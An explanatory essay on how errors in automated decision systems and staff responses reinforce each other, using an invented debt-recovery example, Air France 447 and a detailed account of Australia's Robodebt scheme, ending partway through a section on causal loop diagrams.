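# Joint Human-Machine Failure in Automated Decision Systems with Feedback Loops

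## What it means for people and machines to fail together

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines decisions about people. Some apply fixed rules, such as an income threshold, and others use a model trained on past cases. Governments use them to pay benefits and recover debts, and insurers use them to settle claims. Most still leave some work to people, such as checking a sample of decisions, answering the phone and hearing complaints. In a joint human-machine failure, the machine's errors and those people's responses make each other worse, so fixing only one may not end the harm.

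In this invented example, an agency recovers overpaid benefits. Its software compares what people said they earned with what their employers reported, and it prints 10,000 repayment notices a week, of which 1,000 are wrong. One of the wrong notices goes to Dana. Her employer's name is spelled two ways in the databases, so the software counts her wages twice and demands $900, though she owes nothing. The $900 is a false debt, which is the amount by which a demand exceeds what the person owes.

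Dana calls the agency. The clerk can see the notice but not the calculation behind it, and cannot cancel it. The clerk tells her to find her old payslips and upload them. The agency has now reversed the burden of proof, since Dana must disprove a debt that the agency never established. She calls again on Thursday and again the week after. These are repeat contacts, which happen only because an earlier contact solved nothing.

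The agency also has six checkers who read notices before they go out. Each reads 1,000 a week and catches the 100 errors in them, so together they stop 600 wrong notices and 400 reach the public. At three calls per wrong notice, the agency gets 1,200 calls a week. The queue gets long, and a manager moves two checkers to the phones. Now 600 wrong notices go out and 1,800 calls come in. If a clerk can answer 150 calls a week, the two extra clerks can answer half of the 600 calls that their move added. The manager moves two more checkers, and the weekly totals rise to 800 wrong notices and 2,400 calls.

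The software still gets one notice in ten wrong, but twice as many wrong notices reach the public as at the start. Suppose a programmer halves the software's errors to 500 a week. The two remaining checkers read 2,000 notices and catch 100 errors, so 400 wrong notices still go out, as many as at the start. Bringing back all six checkers without changing the software also gives 400. Reducing the number to 200 takes both changes.

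Unlike a joint failure, a simple software fault or human error leaves everyone else able to do their job. If a programmer types the wrong interest rate into a table, the checkers can spot it and a corrected batch can go out the next day. If a clerk enters $9,000 instead of $900, a colleague can find the mistake.

A machine's errors can weaken the people around it by misleading them as well as by overloading them. They mislead through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what it fails to flag. Human review therefore means a check by someone with the information, time and authority to change the machine's decision, not just the presence of a person somewhere in the process. Dana's clerk lacked both the information and the authority to do this.

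Errors can also feed back into the machine. If Dana gives up and pays, the database records a settled debt. A model later trained on the database will use her payment as evidence that people like her owe money. Her entry is then a contaminated record, which is stored data that reflect the system's earlier decisions, or people's adjustment to them, and that someone later treats as independent evidence.

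### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A reinforcing loop is a chain of effects that returns to its start and enlarges the original change. At the agency, wrong notices produce calls, the calls pull checkers away, and with fewer checkers, more wrong notices go out. A balancing loop also returns to its start, but it reduces the original change. A working complaints process is a balancing loop. Dana's complaint reaches someone who can open the calculation, that person finds the two spellings, a programmer merges them, and the next week fewer notices go wrong and fewer people complain.

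Both loops begin with the same phone call. Which one follows depends largely on what the person who picks up is able to do.

The term "negative feedback" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Engineers use it for a balancing loop, in which the response subtracts from the change, as when a thermostat shuts off the heating. *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2022) uses it for bad news, such as complaints and public criticism. The paper studies Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised welfare debts by income averaging (dividing a year's income evenly over its fortnights and treating the result as what the person earned in each). An engineer who hears that an agency got plenty of negative feedback might conclude that it was correcting itself, when it may only have been getting a lot of complaints, which create a balancing loop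 only if somebody acts on them.

### Systems that damage the organisation around them

Researchers described failures of this kind well before Robodebt. In *Socially self-destructing Systems*, Land and Baskerville (2004) introduced the idea of socially destructive systems, which are information systems whose harm to the people and organisation around them far outweighs their benefits, and may threaten the organisation itself. They studied an electronic briefing system in a naval command headquarters.

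That system did not accurately capture how the headquarters' deputies communicated, which was intricate and depended on social contact. In Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' retelling of the case, parts of the organisational structure then began to break down, gradually and unintentionally. Warner (2006), in a review of *The Social Study of Information and Communication Technology*, the book that contains the chapter, writes that information systems are destructive where they prevent or inhibit the social activities that hold an organisation together. Warner adds that the chapter implies the importance of people talking directly to each other but doesn't fully explore it.

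Such damage could go unnoticed even when the system works as designed. A briefing system can deliver every briefing on time while the deputies stop having the conversations that used to take place around a briefing, and the loss doesn't appear in any log. Land and Baskerville thought the system might have destroyed the headquarters' whole structure had it survived, so the most serious damage in their account is hypothetical.

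The second case, from Drummond's *The Icarus Paradox* (2008), is an insurance company that automated its claims processing to make it faster and more accurate. The system simplified the clerks' work and sped up simple claims, but it could not handle complex ones. Managers had chosen to keep human oversight to a minimum, which made it hard for clerks to check their own work. Productivity rose in the short run, but in the long run costs went up and customer satisfaction fell.

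Drummond's title refers to the wax wings that let Icarus fly and then melted near the sun. Drummond argues that destructive systems grow out of the qualities that made them attractive. At the insurer, the simplification that made easy claims quick also made hard claims go wrong. This was harder to notice because a claim processed quickly counts as a gain that day, while a badly handled one may cost money only when the customer disputes it or leaves. Drummond also blames a gap between how an organisation says it works ("espoused theory") and how it really works ("theory-in-use").

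Early success can also lead to escalation of commitment, in which people keep backing a failing course of action because they have already invested in it or defended it. Managers who have defended a system by citing a year of good productivity figures may keep backing it after it starts to fail.

These are two single case studies, so they show that the pattern can occur but not how often. Both also concern organisations that mainly hurt themselves. An insurer's unhappy customers can go elsewhere, and the falling profit acts as a crude balancing loop. But a person on welfare can't opt out of the government's debt system, as Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out, so a public agency may do a great deal of harm before its own finances suffer.

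### Why simple systems fail on complicated lives

The cyberneticist Ross Ashby's principle of requisite variety best explains the insurer's trouble with complex claims. The Cybernetics Society quotes Ashby's wording of it as "only variety can destroy variety", meaning that a controller must have at least as many distinct responses as the situations it must handle require.

The reasoning is short. Suppose two different disturbances hit a system and the controller answers both in the same way. Then the two outcomes will differ, and at most one of them can be the outcome that anybody wanted. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes the general result as an inequality:

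V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, and K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs before the controller acts. V(E) is the variety left in the things one is trying to keep steady. The terms subtract because each is a logarithm. With eight kinds of disturbance, two responses and no buffer, at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 different outcomes remain, which in bits is 3 − 1 = 2.

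In the invented agency, the disturbances are all the reasons two income records might disagree, such as a misspelled employer, seasonal work, a late payment or an actual overpayment. The software has two responses, sending a notice or not sending one. A rule that ignores differences under $50 would be a buffer. Any other response has to come from people. An experienced clerk adds several, such as calling the employer, asking a question, waiting a week or cancelling the notice. A clerk who may only direct callers to the website has one response, so even a large number of such clerks adds almost nothing to V(R).

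Nobody can list every situation a welfare agency will meet, so the inequality rarely yields a usable number. It still shows that a controller with too few responses must get some cases wrong, however well everybody works. Having enough responses doesn't guarantee correct decisions, since the controller can still pick the wrong one.

### Organisational limits and how one pushes another

Requisite variety concerns the match between a controller and its surroundings. Related research concerns what limits an organisation's ability to respond at all. *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits* (Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, 2017) uses Farjoun and Starbuck's idea of organisational limits, which are bounds on what an organisation can do with its current capabilities. These limits come from its members' thinking, its management, its technology and its environment.

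Limits of thinking restrict what people can notice, interpret and attend to at once. Management sets limits through budgets, deadlines and job descriptions, often for good reasons, because they keep work predictable. Technology is hard to classify because it extends what an organisation can do but also restricts the people who have to use it. For example, a form may stop them from continuing until they fill in every box. The environment imposes legal and physical limits.

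Oliver and colleagues use the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people aboard. Flying an airliner is very different from administering welfare, but the flight recorders make the order of events unusually clear.

The captain went to rest as the aircraft approached a storm, and handed over so casually that it was unclear which of the two remaining pilots was in charge. The technology then reached its limit when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed faster than the tubes' heaters could clear them. The flight control system received inconsistent speeds and disconnected the autopilot, as its designers intended, which also removed the automatic protection against a stall. The pilots now had to fly by hand at high altitude, which airline pilots rarely do, and this pushed them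 past a limit of thinking and experience. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed above its maximum safe altitude. Within about a minute it had passed an environmental limit, leaving the range of conditions in which the air could hold it up.

By then the ice had almost cleared, and the speed readings became valid again 63 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. According to a later simulation, the aircraft would have kept its altitude if the pilot had not moved the stick. But it fell so steeply that its instruments were in conditions their designers had not imagined. The stall warning was designed to go silent at very low indicated speeds to prevent false alarms. The crew correctly pushed the nose down twice, and each time the indicated speed rose enough to set off the warning again. They may well have concluded that the right action was making things worse. The aircraft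 crashed 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

Air France captains had reported nine cases of unreliable speed readings from icing between May 2008 and March 2009, and the first replacement tubes arrived six days before the crash. In the meantime, the airline and the manufacturer assumed that the old tubes were safe enough with a pilot following a procedure as backup. Oliver and colleagues treat this as misjudging the limits of the combined human and technical system. They add that automation erodes pilots' skill at handling unusual situations and also hides the loss, because routine flights don't require that skill.

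They caution that the aircraft case applies only partly to organisations. An aircraft flown beyond its aerodynamic limits falls, whereas an organisation that exceeds its limits may get a concession or a rescue. A welfare agency therefore has far more than four minutes to recover, but it can also operate well beyond its limits for a long time without anything as unmistakable as a crash.

### Judging people and machine as one unit

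An examiner could have tested the tubes and the pilots separately, passed both, and learned little about how they would perform together. In *Joint Cognitive Systems*, Hollnagel and Woods (2005) treat the combination as the unit of study, at any scale from one person with one machine to a whole organisation. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* defines a cognitive system as one that can control what it does. A joint cognitive system is people and machines that together have this control. Linköping University's summary of the approach adds that the performance of the whole matters more than the interaction between its parts, and that the characteristics of the parts can't fully explain that performance.

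Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which Woods and two colleagues later applied the idea. They had 462 nursing students and nurses assess patients with and without an algorithm's help. Accurate predictions improved the participants' judgement, and badly wrong ones made it much worse. Testing the algorithm alone would have shown how often it was wrong, but not how its errors affected the participants' judgement.

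Looking only at joint performance, however, can hide a loss in the system's ability to correct errors. Dana's agency sent the public 400 wrong notices a week when it had six checkers and the original software, and it sent the same number with two checkers and the improved software. Having lost two-thirds of its checkers, the agency will do far worse the next time the software starts making more errors. A joint system therefore has to be judged over time, including by how much correcting it could still do.

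### Three tests for a joint failure

A failure is joint, in the sense defined at the start, if it passes all of these:

1. The machine's errors changed what people did. Staff moved to other work, stopped checking, or followed a wrong output.
2. That change let through further errors or produced new ones.
3. The capacity to correct errors fell over time, so that the organisation caught a smaller share of them or took longer to put them right.

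Flight 447 qualifies as a joint failure. False speed readings led the pilot to climb, the climb caused a stall that confused the instruments, and the crew's ability to cross-check each other broke down and did not recover. Drummond's insurer is harder to classify. The harm was real and clerks struggled to check their work, but managers had chosen to cut oversight, and the published summary doesn't show that the system's errors caused further cuts. The system may be socially destructive, a label based on how much damage a system does, without being a joint failure, which depends on how the damage grows.

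The order of events matters for the same reason. If an agency cuts its checkers to save money and more wrong notices then go out, it has a bad system and a bad budget, and restoring the budget returns errors to their old level. Once the extra errors start to reduce the number of remaining checkers, it has a feedback loop. An agency can guard against this with a stop rule, which sets in advance the condition under which a named person must suspend decisions. For Dana's agency, the condition might be that checkers read fewer than half of the week's notices. The manager's first transfer, which cut the checkers from six to four, would have triggered it.

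## How Robodebt went from design to collapse

Robodebt was the Australian government's automated scheme for finding and recovering overpaid welfare benefits. It began as a pilot in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. "Robodebt" is the popular name for all of the scheme's successive versions. Services Australia, the agency that now pays the benefits, lists four official names for them, and the best known is the Online Compliance Intervention.

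Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, designed and ran it. Social Services handled the policy and law behind the benefits. The Tax Office supplied the income data.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), is the fullest short account. A year earlier, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues had published a study based only on public material, which divides the story into four phases and gives a mechanism for each. Most of what the inquiry later uncovered fits those phases well. The main exception is the first phase, when officials knew far more than the public material showed.

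### What the software replaced

Human Services had compared welfare and tax records for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only started an investigation. Each year staff selected about 20,000 files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient to check for a simple explanation. If there wasn't one, the officer had to use legal powers to get exact payment details from the employer before the department could raise a debt.

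According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officers averaged a person's income fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay was regular. Averaging is roughly accurate for someone on a steady wage.

Robodebt took the officer out of most cases. The software compared the two records and sent the recipient a letter asking them to explain the difference. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't produce acceptable evidence, the software averaged the employer's figure and raised a debt, sometimes with a 10% penalty. This reversed the burden of proof, because the recipient now had to do the officer's old job without the officer's power to compel a company to hand over payslips. Some of the income was five years old, but Human Services had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months.

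The designers also tried to keep people from calling. The Royal Commission found that they had left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to force people to respond online, and that compliance officers had instructions to direct people to the website. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues add that staff had to do this even when they could have helped over the phone. The predicted savings depended on keeping people off the phone, because the scheme was supposed to save mainly staff time.

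### A savings target shapes the design

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call their first mechanism "directing change with limited vision". In their account, ministers and top managers saw welfare mainly as a way to save money and catch overpaid recipients, and they built a scheme around those aims. The department's risk plan for the online system listed only the risk of having too few resources, leaving out the effects on recipients, service and the department's reputation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies, asked whether anyone had modelled how many debts would be too high, and was told that no one had. Staff who raised concerns during the design said managers ignored them.

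The inquiry's documents date the start of Robodebt to 2014, two years before the government's election campaign promises to which the study traces it. In June 2014 the compliance branch of Human Services, under growing pressure to do more reviews, proposed using averaged tax data to decide what people had been entitled to. Lawyers at Social Services warned that this might not be consistent with the law, which bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight. Human Services' own analysis that year found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary.

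In February 2015 Human Services sent ministers a brief acknowledging that the idea would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed to its further development. A few weeks later the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging, and it included a false assurance that there would be no change in how the department assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March 2015, a date recorded in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which found that two officials had acted corruptly at different stages of the affair. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years. (All sums are in Australian dollars.)

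"Limited vision" is therefore too mild a name for part of this phase. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wrote that top management was "unable or unwilling" to foresee the harm, and they couldn't tell which from public documents. Several of the officials already had good warning from the legal advice, and they responded by taking the word "averaging" out of the paperwork. A better forecast would not have helped them much.

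Another warning came from the 2015 pilots, in which only about 40% of recipients made contact. Everyone else would get a debt based on averaging, so the Royal Commission concluded that about 60% of the planned reviews would probably produce inaccurate debts. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces this conclusion and the Commission's finding that the people in charge measured success by the number of reviews and the amount saved. Nobody properly evaluated the pilots before the full launch.

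The online system went to about 1,000 people in a limited release that began in July 2016. It had software faults that sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it counted the same wages twice. Nobody had tested the screens with the people who would have to use them, which Human Services planned to do in 2017.

### Errors at scale overload the staff

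From September 2016 the system sent out 20,000 letters a week, as many as the old process had handled in a year. Human Services estimated that it would carry out about 783,000 reviews in the 2016–17 financial year, 39 times as many as before. The two figures are consistent, since 783,000 letters at 20,000 a week take 39 weeks, about the time left in the Australian financial year at the end of September.

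The second mechanism is "limiting sociotechnical agency", meaning that the scheme restricted what both the software and the people could do about an individual case. The software had one crude way of handling irregular work, which is common among people who go on and off benefits. Staff could have handled it, but that was no longer their job. In Ashby's terms, the scheme lacked requisite variety, and at the new scale this produced many wrong debts.

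By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of everyone subject to the online system. This was worse than the 60% that the pilot had pointed to, although the measures differ slightly. The pilot counted people who made no contact, while the later figure also includes people who went online and confirmed their employer's annual total because it was correct. They were not warned that the software would then spread it evenly over the period the employer had given. Many others never saw the letter, because Human Services used the addresses it had on file and some people had left the benefit system years before. Some of them first heard about their debt from a debt collector.

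Those who did find out called or went to a Centrelink office. The Ombudsman found that Human Services had underestimated how many would do so and had put too few resources into its phone lines. Some staff had received no training, and one customer service officer first heard of the scheme on television. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so staff often couldn't explain it either, and many didn't have permission to fix mistakes they could see. People who called in distress became more distressed, and some became aggressive.

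The most specific evidence on correcting errors comes from a long-time Centrelink worker who spoke to a journalist in January 2017. The worker named five causes of wrong debts:

- double-counted income
- income that should not have counted at all
- wrong figures for the benefits paid
- penalties charged where they didn't apply
- instructions that kept compliance officers from correcting errors

Officers could not check the software's result against evidence the person had already sent in. Human Services Minister Alan Tudge had comments ready for a journalist in less than 15 minutes, but none of them addressed the incorrect debts. The department said a worker's claims were incorrect but also introduced a manual check, which the Royal Commission read as a tacit admission that some of the claims were right.

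There is plenty of evidence on morale, but it is harder to weigh. Riotact (2023) describes anonymous accounts to the Royal Commission, many from staff, of a culture of fear and intimidation. One former employee wrote that colleagues at a service centre had considered the averaging illegal and unfair from the first day. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that public servants felt silenced and that some left the public service. The Canberra Times reports on one who agreed to be named, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland. She warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, but her warning had no effect, and she retired in mid-2017.

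Melissa Donnelly, who leads the main public service union, writes in an opinion piece that Robodebt was the last straw that led "hundreds, if not thousands" of employees to quit. Her figure is a rough estimate, and much of the staff evidence in Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' study also comes from the union. People who write to an inquiry or answer a union are likely to be angrier than average, so these accounts can't show how common the distress was. But they consistently report that staff saw wrong debts and could not correct them, and the department's manual check supports them.

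Meanwhile the labour savings began to shrink. The online system worked so badly that Human Services had to bring in many temporary and labour-hire workers to answer enquiries.

### Collected money keeps the scheme going

By the start of 2017, newspapers and social media were full of accounts of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and there was a report of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to Tudge in December 2016 explaining that averaging produced wrong amounts. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

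Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call their third mechanism "dismissing destructive consequences" and explain it through escalation of commitment. Top managers received information about both the complaints and the money coming in, but they paid more attention to the money because they had started the scheme to collect it. In February 2019 Human Services announced that its income-matching measures had produced about $865 million in savings by the end of 2018.

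Some of that revenue came from errors. A person who owed nothing might pay because disputing the debt was too hard or too stressful. These payments counted as money recovered, so the scheme looked more successful to those overseeing it as more people gave up. Internal reporting made this worse. According to the Royal Commission, briefings to the minister throughout 2016 described record numbers of reviews and large savings but left out the staff's concerns and the system's faults.

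Tudge told the press in January 2017, "The system is working and we will continue with that system." The department briefly paused the online system that month to fix some of its problems, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The system resumed after the Ombudsman reported in April that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Officials had given the Ombudsman an untrue explanation of why Social Services had dropped its earlier legal objection. From then on, ministers and departments cited the Ombudsman's report to answer critics, so an outside check that should have been a balancing loop became a defence of the scheme.

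Between 2017 and 2019 Human Services wrote clearer letters, built a better website, sent some complex cases to staff for manual processing, and gave employees more scope to help. But it did not stop averaging or take back the burden of proof. In August 2018 a law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that the law did not permit this use of averaging. Nobody had the opinion finalised or acted on it, and Human Services went on averaging despite tribunal decisions against the practice.

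The promised savings explain Robodebt's early years better than its later ones. At some point, people inside government realised that the savings would never arrive, partly because of the cost of extra staff and partly because the original estimates had overstated the number and size of the debts. By then, stopping would have meant admitting that the debts already collected had no legal basis. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues allow for this explanation too, citing research showing that people under outside scrutiny often persist to prove their earlier decision right.

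### Lawsuits and public pressure end it

The last mechanism is "generating a societal response". Volunteers behind the hashtag #NotMyDebt helped people challenge their debts and collected their stories on a website. Legal aid offices took on as many cases as they could, but demand put them under extraordinary pressure. Two Federal Court lawsuits, brought by Masterton and Amato, who had both received debts, finally stopped the scheme after the public outcry of early 2017 and the inquiries that followed had failed to.

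In March 2019 government lawyers told Human Services that averaging could not establish that Masterton owed anything. The department recalculated her debt from other evidence, arrived at zero, and hoped the case would end there. The lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the right period. The government then settled Amato's case, and the court made a declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on tax data.

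The inquiry's account suggests that the threat of a court ruling was enough to make the government act, once it had asked its most senior legal adviser for advice. It could have asked at any time since 2014. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues write that a ruling forced the government to act, which is roughly right but implies that the government had fought the point and lost. The announcement came 34 months after the outcry of January 2017, and in 2020 the government agreed to cancel the averaged debts and refund what people had paid on them.

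### What the published totals count

Accounts of Robodebt give very different figures for its size, mostly because they count different things. *Accountability and justice*, a report that argued for a Royal Commission before there was one, counts illegitimate debts. The Royal Commission's overview counts refunds and cancelled debts. *Robodebt*, a case study in the *Australasian Journal of Information Systems*, has the broadest count of people, at more than a million clients affected in some way.

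| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 866,857 | Possible overpayments in the records for 2010–11 to 2012–13, before anyone investigated them | Royal Commission |
| 783,000 | Reviews that Human Services expected to carry out in 2016–17 | Rinta-Kahila and colleagues |
| 700,000 people, $2 billion | Debt notices from July 2016 to October 2019 | Rinta-Kahila and colleagues |
| 433,000 people, $1.73 billion | Illegitimate debts, whether or not the person paid | *Accountability and justice* |
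| 381,000 people, $746 million | People due refunds and the amount refunded | Royal Commission |
| 373,000 people, 470,000 debts | Refunds as announced in May 2020 | Rinta-Kahila and colleagues |
| $1.751 billion | Averaged debts written off | Royal Commission |

The first two rows count cases to be worked on, not debts, since a mismatch between two records may have an innocent explanation. One person with mismatches in two years could be counted twice.

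The 700,000 figure is probably so much larger than 433,000 because it includes many people whose debts were based on better evidence than averaging. The gap between 433,000 and 381,000 seems to be people who received an illegitimate debt but never paid any of it. The 470,000 refunds outnumber the 373,000 people because some people had more than one debt.

The $1.751 billion written off most likely includes the $746 million in refunds, because it is almost the same as the $1.73 billion that *Accountability and justice* gives for all the illegitimate debts. If so, adding the two amounts to get about $2.5 billion would count the refunded debts twice. People had paid about $750 million of the total and still owed about $1 billion when the government cancelled the debts, if this reading is right.

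The savings figures differ for similar reasons. The $1.7 billion in the 2015 budget was the forecast for the first package, and later budgets extended the scheme to more years. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reports that the government planned to save $4.7 billion but saved only $406 million, while the scheme cost $971 million, more than twice what it saved. The $865 million that Human Services announced in February 2019 covered debts up to the end of 2018, a large part of which the government later had to cancel.

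### How much the four-phase study can support

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues analysed 114 documents totalling 684 pages. These included reports by the Ombudsman and the Senate, union and charity submissions, news stories, the department's own media releases and material from #NotMyDebt. Two research assistants and one of the researchers labelled passages with 129 short descriptive codes. The team then grouped the codes into 12 themes and six broader dimensions, and drew up the model of how one led to another.

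The researchers began without a theory and adopted the idea of organisational limits partway through, when it seemed to fit what they were finding. This is a normal way to build a theory from a single case, but because they chose the theory for its fit with Robodebt, that fit is not a test of it. They acknowledge that they interviewed no government decision-makers, so they had to infer what ministers and managers were thinking from their public statements. Many of the researchers' sources were critics of the scheme.

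A study like this can show that each link in the chain has some documentary support and that the events happened in the right order, but not how much each link contributed. For instance, it can't show whether the scheme would have ended sooner if it had brought in half as much money. It also can't show how often automated systems follow the same course. The researchers briefly compare Robodebt with My School, an Australian website for school test results, which also caused a public controversy and two Senate inquiries but stayed online. They suggest that public pressure ends a system only when the harm is severe enough to threaten the organisation, but this is a guess based on one system that ended and one that didn't.

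The Royal Commission later made it possible to check the study against internal documents, which is rare for a case study. The documents support what the study says about the missing phone number, the pressure for savings, the overwhelmed staff and the public defence of the scheme. The study is weakest on what the people at the top knew.

### Applying the three tests

Robodebt passes the first test for a joint failure because the machine's errors changed what people did. Wrong debts led to so many calls and visits that Human Services had to hire temporary staff to answer them. Some recipients also paid money they did not owe because of these debts.

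The second test is whether that change let through further errors or produced new ones. Robodebt differs from Dana's agency in the opening example, where managers moved checkers to the phones. Human Services had taken most of its checkers out of the process before the first letter went out, and the errors spread through the recipients instead. A person who could not reach anyone, or who reached someone unable to explain the letter, was less likely to send in the right evidence in time. When evidence was missing, the software used averaging, which produced another doubtful debt. It is unclear how many debts arose this way, since people also failed to respond for reasons unrelated to overloaded staff, such as an old address. Robodebt probably passes the test, because the loop is plausible and each of its steps has some support.

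The third test, whether the capacity to correct errors fell over time, gives a mixed result. Experienced people left, and temporary workers took over some of the work. But the manual check and the wider staff roles made it easier to correct an individual debt after early 2017 than at Christmas 2016. Correcting the rule itself became harder, because each year added more debts that the government would have to repay, and after April 2017 the government could answer its critics with the Ombudsman's report. Robodebt counts as a joint failure mainly because the rule became harder to correct. The largest single loss of checking came from the original design, which was an ordinary design failure and can be explained without a feedback loop.

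The averaging formula was no worse in 2019 than in 2015, but its results could still get worse because the scheme applied it to more people, to more years of their lives as the government extended it, and to less suitable cases. The old process had picked the 20,000 most suspicious files each year. The first three years of records contained roughly 867,000 mismatches, or about 289,000 a year, so officers had looked at around one in fourteen. The Royal Commission thought those files had probably already yielded most of the money. When the scheme moved on to the other thirteen, it demanded explanations from people who were less likely to owe anything, so the formula could be wrong more often.

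### Failed system or chosen policy

Paul Henman and Peter Whiteford, two Australian scholars of social policy, argue that Robodebt was a policy that people chose, and they object to treating it as a technical failure. On this view, talk of loops and limits makes harm that the government did to other people sound like an accident that happened to the government.

The inquiry's evidence strongly supports this objection. The software averaged incomes because officials wanted it to, and they knew that the results differed from properly calculated debts in 95% of cases. Officials also chose to leave the phone number off the letters and to leave averaging out of the Cabinet proposal. Even if the software had worked perfectly, with no deleted records or duplicated employers, it would still have raised unlawful debts. If the people in charge would have gone ahead whatever a test showed, better testing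 would not have prevented Robodebt. Preventing it would have taken someone outside their control with the power to stop it.

Some of the damage was unintended. The Royal Commission attributed some of the early faults to haste, and so many people called that the government failed to save on staff as it had intended. The feedback loops also help explain why the scheme lasted, because they show how a debt that someone paid out of exhaustion became evidence of success, and why thousands of employees who dealt with the errors every day could do so little about them. A reinforcing loop made it easier for ministers and senior officials to carry on, but it does not excuse their decision to do so. They could have broken the loop in January 2017, when they had the complaints, the whistle-blower's list and the old legal advice available to them.

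*Robodebt*, the case study in the *Australasian Journal of Information Systems*, accommodates the objection better than the four-phase model does. It treats the scheme as a failed public-sector information system, but defines that system to include the politicians and public servants who sponsored it, and the economic and political setting. Choosing a bad policy is therefore one way such a system can fail. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also include ministers and managers, but mostly as people whose narrow view kept them from responding properly. Their model is better for tracing how one effect led to the next, while the case study makes it easier to ask who wanted the scheme and who was affected by it.

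It also separates "users", who operate a system, from "usees", who are affected by it. At an ordinary welfare office, the clerk is the user and the recipient is the usee. Robodebt made recipients both. They had to find the evidence and enter the data on a website that nobody had tested with them. Recipients who did this work badly, or didn't know it was now theirs to do, got the debt.

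## Mapping the feedback loops before launch

Much of what kept Robodebt going, such as the missing phone number and the focus on savings, was part of its design. Anyone who had drawn that design on one sheet of paper in 2015 could have seen that the scheme had several ways to grow and few ways to correct itself. *Distress amplification* (2023), a report on Robodebt by the Australian think tank Per Capita, recommends that governments model such effects, especially the unintended ones, before they redesign a public process.

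A map of the feedback loops helps people understand how a system could go wrong, and it gives an auditor or ombudsman something specific to ask for.

### Drawing a causal loop diagram

A causal loop diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows, each showing that one variable affects another. The variables have to be things that can rise or fall. The Systems Thinker's *Guidelines for Drawing Causal Loop Diagrams* gives the example of a factory, where a broken pump is an event but pump breakdowns across the plant are a variable. In a debt programme, Dana's notice is likewise an event, and the variable is the number of wrong notices a week.

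Each arrow then needs a sign. A plus means that a rise in the first variable makes the second higher than it would otherwise have been, and a fall makes it lower. A minus means the opposite. The arrow from wrong notices to calls gets a plus because more wrong notices lead to more calls, and the arrow from rule corrections to wrong notices gets a minus because more corrections lead to fewer wrong notices. The plus also means that fewer wrong notices lead to fewer calls, but students tend to read a plus as a forecast that the second variable will go up, according to SERC's *Using Causal Loop Diagrams to depict feedback loops*, a guide for science teachers.

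The words "than it would otherwise have been" matter for anything that piles up. If the agency sends fewer notices this week, the pile of unpaid debts may still grow, but more slowly.

The sign of a link in a causal loop diagram can seem to depend on the circumstances. John Sterman of MIT writes in The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams* that this usually means two routes connect the variables, and that the diagram should show both. For example, a longer phone queue makes people angrier, which raises the number of complaints, but it also makes some people hang up before they can complain, which lowers it. An agency that draws only the first route may mistake a drop in complaints for good news. Sterman also warns against linking variables that are only correlated, such as ice cream sales and murders, which both rise in hot weather.

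Each arrow in a loop counts as +1 if its sign is plus and −1 if its sign is minus. The loop is reinforcing if the product of these numbers is positive and balancing if it is negative. Two minuses cancel because a fall in something that holds a variable down lets that variable rise.

Counting the minus signs gives the same answer, since an even number means the loop is reinforcing and an odd number means it is balancing. The rule is easy to get backwards, as Alberta CoLab's online guide *Causal Loop Diagram* does. Sterman recommends the slower check of imagining a small rise in one variable and following it around the loop to see whether it comes back as a further rise or a fall.

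The last step is to mark the slow links, usually with two short lines across the arrow. Moving checkers to the phones shortens the queue this week, so a manager who looks at it on Friday will think the move worked. But the extra wrong notices produce calls only after they reach people's homes.

### One programme with four loops

Suppose Dana's agency had drawn a map before it switched on its software. The main links would look like this:

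| Loop | Links and their signs | Product | Time to go around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | notices sent → (+) money collected → (+) political support → (+) notices sent | + (reinforcing) | Months |
| Calls | unresolved calls → (+) repeat calls → (−) clerk time per call → (−) unresolved calls | + (reinforcing) | Days |
| Complaints | wrong notices → (+) complaints → (+) fault reports to programmers → (+) corrections to the rule → (−) wrong notices | − (balancing) | Weeks |
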